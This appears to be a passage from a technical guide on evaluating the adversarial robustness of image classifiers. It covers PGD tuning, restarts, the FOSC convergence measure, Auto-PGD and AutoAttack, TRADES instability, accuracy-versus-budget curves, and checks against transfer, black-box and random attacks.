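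An attack that finds an adversarial example can lose it on the next step, because PGD with a fixed step size keeps moving the input. Attack code should therefore check the input at every step and keep any adversarial example it finds. *Indicators of Attack Failure* uses the term "silent success" for attacks that find an adversarial example but don't return it.

An evaluator should try several step sizes, from a small fraction of ε up to ε or more, each with enough iterations to pass the reach test. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues did this in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018) for MNIST classifiers, with a budget of 76.5 on the 0–255 scale. The default attack passed the basic reach test because its 40 steps of 2.55 add up to 102. The table gives robust accuracy on 1,000 images under that attack and two stronger ones. Clean logit pairing and logit squeezing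 are related to adversarial logit pairing but need less computation and train on clean images with added noise.

| Training method | 40 steps of 2.55 | 200 steps of 50 | 200 steps of 50, 10,000 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| Adversarial training with adversarial logit pairing | 96.6% | 93.8% | 85.7% |

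Larger steps and more iterations removed almost half of logit squeezing's apparent robustness, and restarts removed most of the rest. Adversarial training lost only about 7 points in total. Adding logit pairing to adversarial training seemed to help under the default attack, but under the strongest attack the combination did slightly worse than adversarial training alone. That difference is small for 1,000 images, but it doesn't support the claim that pairing helped.

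### Restarts

A restart runs the attack again from a new random point within the budget, and the input counts as robust only if it survives every run. If a single run succeeds on an input with probability $p$, then $r$ independent runs find an adversarial example with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^r$$

Ten restarts have a 95% chance of success if $p$ is about 0.26, but only a 1% chance if $p$ is 0.001. With $p$ at 0.001, 10,000 restarts almost always succeed.

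Mosbach and colleagues found inputs of both kinds. They ran PGD 10,000 times on individual images and plotted the final losses, using a loss of −ln(0.1), or about 2.3, as a threshold. Above this value, the correct digit has a probability below one tenth, so at least one of the nine other digits must have a higher probability and the network misclassifies the image. For some images, PGD reached this threshold only from a good starting point.

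Carlini and colleagues report that at least ten random starting points have worked well in earlier research. Ten is a reasonable minimum, but 10,000 restarts on every input would take too much compute for most networks. Evaluators can save compute by restarting only on inputs the attack has not yet broken. They can then apply the doubling test to the number of restarts. If twenty restarts break noticeably more inputs than ten, the result has not converged.

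### Measuring how far the attack could still climb

A flat loss curve can't be compared with a known target, because nobody knows the highest loss within the budget. Wang and colleagues proposed a measure with a target of zero, the first-order stationary condition (FOSC). It estimates how much the loss could still rise within the budget if the current slope stayed the same everywhere.

Let $x$ be the original input, $x_t$ the attack's current point, $\delta = x_t - x$ the displacement so far, and $g$ the gradient of the loss at $x_t$. The measure is

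$$c(x_t) = \max_{x' \in B} \langle x' - x_t,\, g \rangle$$

where $B$ is the set of allowed inputs and the angle brackets denote the inner product. For an ℓ∞ budget, the maximum has a simple formula:

1. Write any allowed point as $x' = x + d$, where every entry of $d$ lies between −ε and ε. Then $x' - x_t = d - \delta$.
2. The inner product splits into $\langle d, g\rangle - \langle \delta, g\rangle$, and only the first part depends on $d$.
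3. To make $\langle d, g\rangle$ as large as possible, set each entry of $d$ to ε where the gradient is positive and to −ε where it is negative. Each pixel then contributes $\varepsilon |g_i|$, for a total of $\varepsilon \lVert g \rVert_1$.

The result is

$$c(x_t) = \varepsilon \lVert g \rVert_1 - \langle \delta, g \rangle = \sum_i |g_i|\,\big(\varepsilon - \mathrm{sign}(g_i)\,\delta_i\big)$$

Each term in the sum on the right is the size of the slope at a pixel multiplied by the distance that the pixel can still move uphill. Suppose that ε is 8, the gradient at two pixels is (0.5, −0.2), and the displacement is (8, −3). The first pixel is already at its limit and contributes nothing. The second can still decrease by 5, at a slope of 0.2, so the measure is 5 × 0.2 = 1.

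No term in the sum can be negative, so the measure is zero only if every pixel either has zero gradient or is already at its limit in the direction that raises the loss. This is a constrained stationary point, where no small allowed move raises the loss to first order. It may be the maximum within the budget, but it may also be a lower local maximum, a saddle point or even a local minimum.

A masked gradient of zero also gives a perfect score, because both parts of the formula are zero when $g = 0$, wherever the attack is. ResNet-20, the ballot network whose gradient was zero on all 1,000 images, would have appeared fully converged before the attack took its first step. The measure is therefore useful only alongside the gradient norm. A value near zero is a good sign if the gradient is clearly nonzero and the pixels have reached their limits.

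The number grows and shrinks with the scale of the loss, so a threshold chosen for one model may not suit another. The formula also ignores the limits on pixel values. A white pixel can't get brighter, but the formula still includes the unused budget above it, so the number can stay positive after the attack has converged. Replacing ε with the distance each pixel can actually move corrects this.

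The name is also confusing because *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) uses it for the average gradient norm. That version flags only high values, so it would miss zero gradients.

Wang and colleagues tested FOSC on an eight-layer network for CIFAR-10. They attacked the test images with ten steps of PGD and sorted the results into 20 groups by FOSC. Groups with lower FOSC had higher losses and lower accuracy, in a roughly linear relation. On 20 randomly chosen images, FOSC fell steadily toward zero during the attack, while the losses leveled off at widely different values. These results support FOSC as a convergence check on a network with informative gradients.

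### Auto-PGD

Croce and Hein tried to remove the manual search for a step size. In their experiments, PGD with a fixed step size tended to level off at a loss well below what a better attack reached, whichever step size they chose. Their alternative, Auto-PGD, starts with large steps to explore the allowed region and shortens them when progress slows, so the user sets only the number of iterations.

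1. Start with a step size of 2ε, enough to take a pixel from one limit to the other in a single step.
2. At each iteration, compute an ordinary PGD step. Move by three quarters of it plus one quarter of the previous movement, and project the result back into the budget.
3. Review progress at fixed checkpoints. In a run of 100 iterations these fall at 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.
4. Halve the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. Also halve it if the step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint and the best loss hasn't improved since then.
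5. After halving the step size, continue from the best point found so far.

With a budget of 8/255, the attack starts with steps of 16/255. If the loss rises on only 15 of the first 22 steps, or 68%, the attack halves its step size to 8/255 and returns to the best point it has found. This rule would also fix the attack in the example above that alternated between 2 and 4, because its loss had stopped improving.

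Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD (three step sizes, each with and without momentum) on 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness. With cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. On average, it reduced accuracy to 54.00%, slightly lower than the 54.84% left by the best single version of PGD. Its main benefit is that the step size doesn't have to be tuned for each model, since the best choice varied a lot between models. Most of the models on which Auto-PGD did worse had masked gradients, and on those PGD did best with its largest step size, 2ε. Croce and Hein describe PGD with such large steps as an "informed random search".

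### AutoAttack

A well-chosen step size doesn't help if the attack climbs the wrong loss. On one CIFAR-10 model, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left 89.48% accuracy, while a targeted version with the DLR loss left 0%. Croce and Hein therefore combined four attacks into a package called AutoAttack, with settings that stay the same for every model:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss.
- Auto-PGD with a targeted DLR loss, aimed in turn at nine wrong classes.
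- FAB, a gradient attack that looks for the smallest change that causes an error.
- Square Attack, a black-box attack based on random search.

Each gradient attack runs for 100 iterations, and an input counts as robust only if it survives all four.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from recent papers. It found lower robust accuracy than published for all but one of the 49 deterministic models, by more than 10 points for 13 of them and more than 30 points for eight. On the remaining model, it came within 0.03 points of the published figure, which the model's designers had obtained with 180 restarts of 200 iterations each. It also found lower accuracy than published in all nine results for randomized defenses. AutoAttack did this without any tuning, so the comparison shows that researchers had often tuned their own attacks badly or used unsuitable losses.

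Even AutoAttack can stop too early. On the k-winners-take-all defense, Square Attack was the strongest of its four attacks and reduced accuracy to 20.44% with the standard 5,000 queries. With 10,000 queries and ten restarts, it reduced accuracy to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defenses and don't claim it to be the strongest possible attack.

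The package has since become the default. It is the standard tool of RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust models, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes its popularity to fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and a diverse set of attacks, all of which respond to the 2019 checklist. The convergence checks adjust the step size during a run, but they don't show whether 100 iterations were enough, so the doubling test is still worth running.

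Some researchers also run only part of AutoAttack. To save compute, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) omits FAB, which was much less effective on its models, and attacks a fixed quarter of the CIFAR test images. Its accuracies are about half a percentage point above the RobustBench figures. They are acceptable for comparing models under identical conditions but aren't interchangeable with full AutoAttack results.

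### Overestimated robustness in TRADES

The gap between a short PGD run and AutoAttack can be much larger, even for a respected defense. TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, minimizes the ordinary loss on clean images plus a penalty, weighted by β, for changing the prediction when an attack perturbs the image. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) treated TRADES as free of gradient masking and reported that plain PGD and AutoAttack gave equivalent results on it.

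Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, found that this depends on the training run. They trained the same ResNet-18 on the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100 with β = 3 and a budget of 8/255, changing only the random seed. From each run, they kept the version of the network that did best against ten steps of PGD. The table compares two of the runs.

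| Training run | No attack | PGD, 10 steps | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.63% | 24.41% | 23.93% | 20.27% |
| Unstable | 55.93% | 28.72% | 19.24% | 10.42% |

Anyone choosing between these networks by clean accuracy and short PGD would pick the unstable one, which is only half as robust under AutoAttack. Selecting checkpoints with PGD makes this more likely, because masked gradients raise the score used to choose them. A better gradient attack removed about half of the 18-point gap. Most of the remaining drop came from Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients and reduced accuracy to 12.15% on its own. More iterations alone would therefore probably not have revealed the full problem.

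Li and colleagues trained ten networks for each combination of settings and called a run unstable if accuracy under PGD was at least 8 points higher than under Square Attack. With β = 3 and a learning rate of 0.1, all ten runs were unstable at a batch size of 128, seven at 256 and none at 512. With β = 1, all ten were unstable at every batch size. With β = 6, one was unstable at the smallest batch size and none at the others. Instability was rarer on CIFAR-10, where one run out of six was unstable at β = 1 and none at higher values. The earlier report that PGD and AutoAttack agree on TRADES may well have been right for the networks it tested.

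In an unstable training run, FOSC rose sharply at epoch 102, while accuracy under PGD fluctuated only slightly. The loss surface had become jagged, so PGD ended at points where the gradient was still large and many pixels had not moved as far as allowed in the direction that increases the loss. Masking therefore raises FOSC when the loss surface is jagged but lowers it to zero when the surface is flat. An evaluator should investigate both a high FOSC and a zero FOSC that comes with a zero gradient.

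Some runs recovered on their own after a large training step. Li and colleagues imitated this by adding random noise to the first ten batches of images in the next epoch whenever FOSC passed a threshold. The average gap between PGD and AutoAttack fell from 14.7 points to 4.5, close to the 4.3 points of regular runs, and accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 12.9% to 20.0%. Their procedure also excludes checkpoints with high FOSC values from selection, and the reported averages don't separate the effect of the noise from that of better selection.

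### Reading the attack's path

Li and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between gradients at different steps of an attack and found that it fell when masking appeared. This does not establish the reverse, that a smooth, well-aligned attack path means the result can be trusted.

*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) tested how closely such measurements track robustness. The study trained three copies of a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small grayscale clothing images. One was trained on clean images and the other two with adversarial training, at budgets of 0.1 and 0.2 on a 0–1 scale. The study recorded 3,000 attack paths per network, each with 20 steps of PGD from one random start, and measured robust accuracy with a separate attack that used three restarts.

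| Training | Robust accuracy at 0.1 | Robust accuracy at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.1 | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.2 | 75.26% | 68.24% |

For the two adversarially trained networks, the average loss rose smoothly, leveled off before the last step and ended at similar values, 0.388 and 0.440. These losses come from attacks with a budget of 0.1, where the networks' robust accuracy differs by only about 2 points, so similar values are expected. Durgule contrasts them with the 60-point difference in robust accuracy at a budget of 0.2 and concludes that loss curves don't reliably reveal how robust a network is. The comparison does show that a settled loss curve at one budget gives no assurance about a larger budget.

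The evidence on gradient direction is stronger, because it comes from a budget at which the two networks are about equally robust. At the first step, the average cosine similarity between successive gradients was 0.758 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained at 0.2. So poor alignment doesn't prove that a network is masking its gradients, any more than good alignment proves that it is robust.

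Durgule found that the number of steps before the first error separated the networks most clearly. The network trained on clean images usually failed after one step, while many images survived all 20 steps on the network trained at 0.2. However, the share of images that survive to the last step is the robust accuracy under a single-start attack, so any weakness in the attack also affects this measure. Durgule tested only one small architecture on one dataset and didn't run AutoAttack to check whether the surviving images were really robust.

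## Larger budgets and unbounded perturbations

Running the same attack at several budgets checks its results against facts that hold for every model, so the evaluator doesn't need to know the model's true robustness. An attack can look converged at the claimed budget and still produce results that contradict one of these facts at a larger budget.

### Why the success rate cannot fall

Let $B_\varepsilon(x)$ be the set of inputs within ε of the original input $x$. If $\varepsilon_1 < \varepsilon_2$, the larger set contains the smaller one. Now let $s^*_\varepsilon(x)$ be 1 if $B_\varepsilon(x)$ contains an input that the model gets wrong, and 0 if it doesn't. An adversarial example in the smaller set is also in the larger one, so

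$$s^*_{\varepsilon_1}(x) \le s^*_{\varepsilon_2}(x)$$

This holds for each input, so it also holds for the average over inputs, which is the success rate of the best possible attack. For a randomized model, the same argument applies to the highest probability of error anywhere in the set.

PGD can violate the inequality because it starts afresh at each budget and may take a different path. In the earlier example, the model errs only if one pixel rises by between 2.5 and 3.5, and the loss peaks at 3. Suppose the attack starts at 0 and takes ten steps, each a quarter of the budget. With a budget of 4, it takes steps of 1 and reaches 3 on the third step. With a budget of 16, it alternates between 4 and 0 for all ten steps and never finds the error.

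In *When Normalization Selects the Sign*, Friedewald, Alla and colleagues (2026) used this step-size rule on a small simulated quantum classifier that detects false data in power-grid measurements. They ran PGD separately at each budget and followed the loss on one example in each of 40 evaluations. In 35 of them the loss never fell as the budget grew, but in the other five it fell at least once.

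FGSM is especially prone to becoming less effective as the budget grows, because its single step always lands at the edge of the budget and skips smaller perturbations. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) tested a CIFAR-10 network trained on FGSM examples with a budget of 16/255. FGSM raised the network's accuracy from 71% on clean images to 77% at 8/255 and 88.5% at 16/255, while PGD reduced it to 0% at both budgets.

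An attack may also be unable to use a larger budget if its step size and number of steps stay fixed. Ten steps of 2/255 move a pixel by at most 20/255, so an attack that starts from the original image returns the same images at budgets of 32/255 and 64/255. Larger steps solve this but may jump over adversarial examples, so a larger budget usually needs more steps as well.

Randomized defenses may also need more EoT draws. *DRIFT* (2025) compared PGD with 5 and 20 draws per step on such a defense. The extra draws lowered accuracy by about 6 points at 1/255 and by about 19 points at 4/255 and 8/255. Using five draws throughout would have made the accuracy curve too high everywhere, and much too high at the larger budgets.

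A simple fix is to keep every adversarial example found at a smaller budget and count it at all larger ones, as Friedewald and colleagues did. This is legitimate because those examples remain within the limit, but it guarantees that the curve never rises. The evaluator should therefore run the monotonicity check on the separate runs, before combining them. One of the four masking checks that Friedewald and colleagues report as passed is that the combined loss never falls, but their procedure ensures this for any attack, so the informative result is the count of 35 out of 40.

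### Attacks with no limit

With no limit on the perturbation, the attacker can replace a photograph of a cat with any image that the model labels "dog". The success rate must therefore reach 100% for any model that gives at least two different answers. For images, a budget of 255/255 is the same as no limit.

To run the check, the evaluator removes the projection onto the budget but keeps pixel values in their valid range. The reach test still applies. For example, turning a black pixel white in steps of 2/255 takes 128 steps.

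### The gray-picture bound

A weaker bound applies at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 on a 0–1 scale, or about 128/255. Every pixel value lies within 0.5 of the midpoint, so the attacker can turn every image into the same solid gray picture. The model then has to give every image the same label. If the test set has ten classes of equal size, that label is right for one image in ten, so robust accuracy can be at most 10%. A model that picks a label at random for the gray picture also averages 10%. With unequal classes, the limit is the share of the largest class.

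An unbounded attack should bring accuracy to 0% because it can replace each image with one from another class. Gomes also expects 0%, but because the attack could turn every pixel gray. That argument only brings accuracy down to 10% with ten classes, since the model may still label the gray picture correctly for one class. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, a cross-entropy attack left one small network with 50% accuracy at 255/255, which matches the gray-picture bound for two classes but is still 50 points too high.

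Any two images with different labels give a similar bound. If they are a distance $d$ apart, a budget of $d/2$ lets the attacker turn both into their average, and the model can classify only one of them correctly. A budget of $d$ lets the attacker turn one image into the other. Carlini and colleagues note that the median ℓ2 distance from an MNIST digit to the most similar image with a different label is less than 9. Any claim that a defense withstands a median ℓ2 perturbation larger than that must be wrong.

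Below these budgets, evaluators have to rely on judgment. Carlini and colleagues observe that ℓ∞ noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognizable, while people can often still read an MNIST digit at 0.3. High accuracy on unrecognizable images is suspicious, but there is no proof that it is impossible.

### Drawing the curve

A plot of accuracy against budget combines all these checks. It starts with the clean accuracy at a budget of zero, includes the claimed budget and several points on either side, and continues until accuracy reaches 0%. For images, it makes sense to include budgets of 128/255 and 255/255, where the two bounds apply.

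The evaluator should attack the same inputs at every budget and compare the results input by input. Suppose the attack breaks 20 new inputs at a larger budget but fails on 5 that it broke at a smaller one. Average accuracy falls as expected, but the attack has missed 5 adversarial examples that the evaluator already has.

PGD needs a separate run for each budget. Carlini and colleagues suggest saving compute with a binary search on each input, which tries a middle budget, then a smaller one if the attack succeeds or a larger one if it fails. Eight runs are enough to find the smallest successful budget among the 255 possible values. But the search assumes monotonicity, so it can hide the violations that the curve should reveal. It is safer to run the full set of budgets on a few hundred inputs first.

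Some attacks look for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, and a single run per input then gives the whole curve. Accuracy at budget ε is the share of inputs whose smallest known adversarial perturbation is larger than ε. If $A(\varepsilon)$ is this accuracy and $d(x)$ is the smallest perturbation found for input $x$, with $d(x) = 0$ if the model already gets $x$ wrong, then

$$\text{mean of } d(x) = \int_0^\infty A(\varepsilon)\, d\varepsilon$$

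The area under the curve is therefore the average distance to an error. The median distance is the budget at which the curve crosses 50%.

Researchers score unbounded attacks by distance because the success rate should be 100% whether the model is fragile or robust. Carlini (2018), in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, recommends either reporting the mean or median distance, or stating a threshold and counting any adversarial example beyond it as a failure. Some attacks start from an image of another class and work back toward the original. These attacks always pass the unbounded check, so only the distance shows how well they worked.

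When two models' curves are compared, the horizontal axis has to measure what the attacker is limited in, which in a security evaluation is usually the change to the original input. The choice of axis can change which model scores higher. Friedewald and colleagues compared a version of their classifier that scales its inputs down with one that doesn't. With the same limits on the physical measurements, the scaled version had slightly higher average accuracy across the curve, 0.395 compared with 0.359. They then gave the unscaled version smaller budgets, to equalize an upper bound on how strongly the perturbation could affect the circuit, and the unscaled version had the higher average, 0.539.

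At large budgets, the curve also stops measuring robustness. If the attacker changes an image of a cat into an image of a dog, "dog" is the correct answer, but it is still scored as an error. Friedewald and colleagues had this problem in their first evaluation, which added false data to clean recordings and kept the label "clean". Such errors can be used to test whether the attack works, but they are not evidence that the model is weak.

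### Reading the curve

The accuracies in this table are invented. They describe attacks on three models for ten balanced classes, each with a claimed budget of 8/255.

| Budget | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 66% | 66% | 66% |
| 8/255 | 48% | 52% | 50% |
| 16/255 | 22% | 41% | 30% |
| 32/255 | 4% | 38% | 38% |
| 128/255 | 0% | 38% | 57% |

Model A's curve falls steadily to zero and gives no reason to suspect the attack.

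Model B's curve levels off at 38%, above the gray-picture bound of 10% at 128/255. The evaluator should first measure the largest pixel change in the images that the attack returns. If it is 20/255 at both of the largest budgets, the attack probably took ten steps of 2/255 and could not change the pixels any further. Larger steps or more of them will fix this. If the images do use the full budget, or if they barely differ from the originals, the evaluator should check the gradients and the loss next.

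Model C's accuracy rises from 30% to 38% between 16/255 and 32/255, so for at least 8 of every 100 inputs the attack succeeded at the smaller budget but failed at the larger one. True accuracy is at most 30% at 32/255 and at most 10% at 128/255. One likely cause of the rise is a step size that grows with the budget until the attack jumps over the adversarial examples, which smaller steps and more iterations would test. Another is a loss that stops giving useful gradients far from the original image, in which case a loss based on the logits may help. Carrying earlier successes forward would change the last two accuracies on the curve to 30%, which would hide the sign of overshooting and make the curve look like a milder version of Model B's.

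### From large budgets to the claimed one

Researchers often cite accuracy that falls to zero as the perturbation budget grows as evidence against gradient masking. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) does so for a defense whose accuracy falls steadily to zero under seven-step PGD. Räber and colleagues made a similar argument for image compression. But a large budget contains far more adversarial examples, so a crude attack can find one there and still miss the few that exist within the claimed budget.

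PGD can overstate a defense's robust accuracy even when that accuracy falls to 0% as the budget grows. *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that its defense's accuracy under 40-step PGD was 44.83% at 8/255, 26.59% at 16/255, 14.66% at 32/255, 8.12% at 64/255 and 0% at the largest budget. The paper concludes that the defense does not use gradient masking. However, AutoAttack reduced accuracy at 8/255 to 39.43%, so PGD had overstated it by more than 5 points.

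Gomes's results include much larger errors. The table compares two published CIFAR-10 defenses with nine others from the same study. PGD ran for 25 iterations.

| Defense | PGD, 8/255 | PGD, 16/255 | PGD, no limit | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Scatter | 67.5% | 61.5% | 0% | 39% |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 73.5% | 70% | 4% | 39% |
| Nine others (range) | 35.5–66.5% | 8–38.5% | 0% | 33.5–61.5% |

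Feature Scatter passed the unbounded check, but PGD overstated its accuracy at 8/255 by at least 28.5 points. Adversarial Interpolation narrowly failed the check, and PGD overstated its accuracy by at least 34.5 points. For the other nine defenses, the PGD and AutoAttack accuracies differed by 1 to 8 points.

The slope near the claimed budget would have been a better warning than the end of the curve. When the budget doubled from 8/255 to 16/255, the nine other defenses lost between 26 and 34 points under PGD, while Feature Scatter lost 6 and Adversarial Interpolation lost 3.5. This fits the advice in *Obfuscated gradients give a false sense of security* that a significantly larger budget should make an attack significantly more successful.

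These results also weaken an argument in *Stylized Adversarial Defense* (2020), which cites as evidence against gradient masking that its accuracy at large budgets follows a similar trend to Feature Scatter's. Randomness can also hide a defense's vulnerability from these checks. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) describes a noise-based defense that shows neither of the budget warning signs but is still vulnerable to an attack with EoT.

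An attack that fails even with no limit on the perturbation certainly has a fault, but that fault may not affect the claimed result. The attack on Model B can move a pixel by 20/255, which is enough to cross the whole allowed range at 8/255. Letting it move pixels further would lower the last two figures but might leave the 52% unchanged. This happened with the ballot network ResNet-20, whose result at 8/255 held after the attack was repaired. The unbounded result also depends on which attack is used. *Indicators of Attack Failure* reports failed unconstrained attacks on several well-regarded models, including a defense that Gomes's version of PGD reduced to 0%. The evaluator has to find the fault, repair it and rerun the attack at the claimed budget.

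### Defenses that reject inputs

Some defenses can refuse to classify an input that looks suspicious. If a refusal counts as a success for the defender, an attack must find an input that the model accepts and misclassifies. The gray-picture bound then no longer applies, because the model can reject gray pictures. The unbounded check still applies, because the attacker can swap in an ordinary image of another class that the model accepts. The only exceptions are models that accept images from at most one class, such as a model that rejects everything.

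An ordinary loss may drive the attack into the rejection region and leave it there. If the model treats rejection as an extra class $r$, the attacker can use the logits to maximize

$$\max_{j \neq y,\, r} z_j \;-\; \max(z_y, z_r)$$

This is positive exactly when a wrong class scores higher than both the correct class and rejection. If a separate detector makes the decision, the attack also has to keep the detector's score below its threshold.

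*Indicators of Attack Failure* examined two defenses of this kind on 100 images each. Deep Neural Rejection adds a rejection class, and its accuracy was 75% in the original evaluation. The attack used there had not converged and sometimes got trapped in the rejection class. It failed on all ten images tested even without a limit on the perturbation. An attack with more iterations and a loss that avoids the rejection class reduced accuracy to 3%. Auto-PGD with ordinary cross-entropy reduced it to 2%, so poor optimization may explain more of the original result than the rejection class does.

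The study tested one of the detectors from the second defense, Turning a Weakness into a Strength. The original attack left 77% accuracy and failed on eight of ten images even with no limit on the perturbation. Doubling the steps to 100 and normalizing the gradient reduced accuracy to 1%. The choice of loss mattered greatly here. Auto-PGD left 3% accuracy with cross-entropy but 68% with the DLR loss, which gave the attack no way to avoid rejection.

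If a defense can reject inputs, its curve depends on the rejection threshold. A stricter threshold makes the defense look more robust because it rejects more inputs, including clean ones. The evaluator should fix the threshold before running the attacks and report how many clean images the model rejects. Carlini and colleagues also recommend a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which here shows how much clean accuracy the defense loses as the threshold gets stricter.

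## Comparing gradient attacks with single-step, black-box, transfer and random attacks

A fault that weakens an attack at every budget can leave its budget curve looking normal. The evaluator can therefore compare PGD with a different kind of attack on the same inputs, one that has less information or less freedom to search. If the second attack breaks inputs that PGD missed, PGD needs to be fixed.

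| Should be stronger | Should be weaker | Likely cause of a reversal |
|---|---|---|
| PGD with many steps | A single gradient step | PGD is stuck at a local maximum, or its steps are too small |
| White-box gradient attack | Black-box attack that queries the model | Masked gradients or an unsuitable loss |
| Attack on the defended model | Attack transferred from a substitute model | The defense's gradients are less useful than the substitute's |
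| Gradient attack | Random noise | The gradients are useless, or the attack code has a bug |

The best possible attack with full access to the model is at least as strong as any single-step, black-box, transfer or random attack, because it could include that attack. But whether PGD beats them depends on its settings and on how much compute each attack gets. A black-box attack with a million queries per image may beat 20 steps of PGD only because PGD stopped too early. When one of these attacks beats PGD, the evaluator should first check whether PGD still loses with more steps and restarts.

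### Comparing input by input

Average success rates can hide a reversal. Suppose that a model classifies 100 images correctly when nobody attacks it. PGD breaks 40 of them, and a black-box attack also breaks 40, but mostly different ones:

| | Black-box attack succeeds | Black-box attack fails |
|---|---|---|
| PGD succeeds | 10 | 30 |
| PGD fails | 30 | 30 |

PGD and the other attack each give a robust accuracy of 60% on the same 100 images. Only 30 images survive both attacks, so the true robust accuracy is at most 30%. PGD missed adversarial examples on 30 images that the other attack broke, but comparing the averages doesn't reveal this because they are equal. If PGD also broke 15 of the images that now survive both attacks, it would break 55 images, compared with 40 for the other attack, and still miss the same 30.

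Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend taking the worst result for each input before averaging. Let $c(a, x_i)$ be 1 if the model still classifies input $x_i$ correctly after attack $a$, and 0 if it doesn't. Then

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_{a} c(a, x_i) \;\le\; \min_{a} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c(a, x_i)$$

The left side is the per-example robust accuracy, and the right side is the accuracy under the best single attack. If two attacks each leave 60% accuracy, the left side can be anywhere from 20% to 60%.

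Accuracy under the best single attack is often close to accuracy under all attacks together. On Mądry's adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, Croce and Hein found 44.28% accuracy under the best single attack in AutoAttack and 44.04% under all four together. The gap was larger on another CIFAR-10 model, where the two best attacks left 33.61% and 31.19% accuracy and all four together left 29.35%. Per-example figures also give each defense a single number, so two defenses can be compared even when each does better against a different attack.

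When only the black-box attack breaks an input, a useful test is to compute PGD's loss on the final images from both attacks. If the black-box image has the higher loss, PGD failed to maximize its loss. If it has the lower loss, PGD was maximizing the wrong function, which can happen with cross-entropy. Suppose a model with ten classes gives the correct class a probability of 0.15 and every other class less. It classifies the input correctly, and the loss is 1.90. If it gives the correct class 0.4 and a wrong class 0.6, it misclassifies the input, but the loss is only 0.92. A loss based on the difference between logits avoids this problem.

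Taking the worst result across attacks requires more care when the model is randomized. If a model misclassifies an image in 10% of runs without any attack, ten useless attacks have a 65% chance of producing at least one error. Croce and Hein average each attack's results over five runs before choosing the better attack for each input. Testing the chosen images again with fresh randomness would remove any remaining bias toward lucky runs.

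### Single-step attacks

FGSM takes a single step to the edge of the perturbation budget, so it occasionally succeeds where an iterative attack gets stuck. Suppose one pixel can take any value from −1 to 1, and the model misclassifies the image when the pixel exceeds 0.9. As the pixel increases from 0, the loss rises until 0.3, falls until 0.6, then rises again. FGSM starts at 0, jumps to 1 and succeeds. PGD with steps of 0.1 also starts at 0 but gets stuck near the local maximum at 0.3. *Obfuscated gradients give a false sense of security* identifies local optima like this as the likely cause when single-step attacks outperform iterative ones.

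Under an ℓ∞ budget, an evaluator can guarantee that a single PGD run does at least as well as FGSM on every input by starting from the original image, using a step size of at least ε, and keeping every adversarial example the run finds. The first step, after projection, then produces exactly the FGSM image.

PGD outperforming FGSM, as expected, is only weak evidence that PGD works, because FGSM is easy to resist. Carlini and colleagues point out that FGSM's inventors never intended it as a strong attack and that many defenses stop it almost completely. PGD can beat FGSM by a wide margin and still miss most of the adversarial examples.

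### Transfer attacks

A transfer attack needs no gradients from the defense, so it can succeed where gradient masking stops PGD. *Indicators of Attack Failure* used 100 images to test a defense that applies JPEG compression before a network whose last layer also distorts gradients. A direct attack couldn't get gradients through the compression and left accuracy at 85%. Attacks made on the undefended network and transferred to the defended one lowered it to between 51% and 74%. The transfer attacks' greater success pointed to a fault in the direct attack. After BPDA fixed this fault, the direct attack lowered accuracy to 1%.

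A failed transfer attack is poor evidence of robustness. In the same results, even the best of the three transfer attacks left accuracy 50 points too high. An image that fools the substitute exploits the substitute's errors, and the defended model may make different ones, so further optimization on the substitute doesn't necessarily help.

The success of a transfer attack depends heavily on the substitute model. Carlini and colleagues suggest using one as similar as possible to the defended model and training it on the same data. If the defense adds layers to an ordinary network, that network is a good first choice. They also recommend trying an adversarially trained model and making examples that fool several substitutes at once. The attack should continue until the substitute assigns high confidence to the wrong class, since examples that barely cross the decision boundary transfer badly.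 The weakest transfer attack on the JPEG defense used such examples.

If a transferred image fools the model on an input where PGD failed, the evaluator can start further PGD runs from that image, because it lies within the perturbation budget. The evaluator still has to find out why the defense's own gradients didn't lead PGD to it.

### Random sampling

The simplest comparison ignores the model's structure altogether. The evaluator draws random perturbations within the budget and checks whether any of them causes an error. The formula is the same as for restarts. If a fraction $p$ of the allowed region is adversarial, $n$ independent uniform draws find at least one adversarial example with probability

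$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If $p$ is one in 100,000, then at least one of 100,000 draws succeeds with probability of about 63%. The table shows how quickly the method becomes useless as the adversarial fraction shrinks.

| Adversarial fraction | 10,000 draws | 100,000 draws | 1,000,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% | 63% | almost 100% |
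| 1 in 10 million | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |

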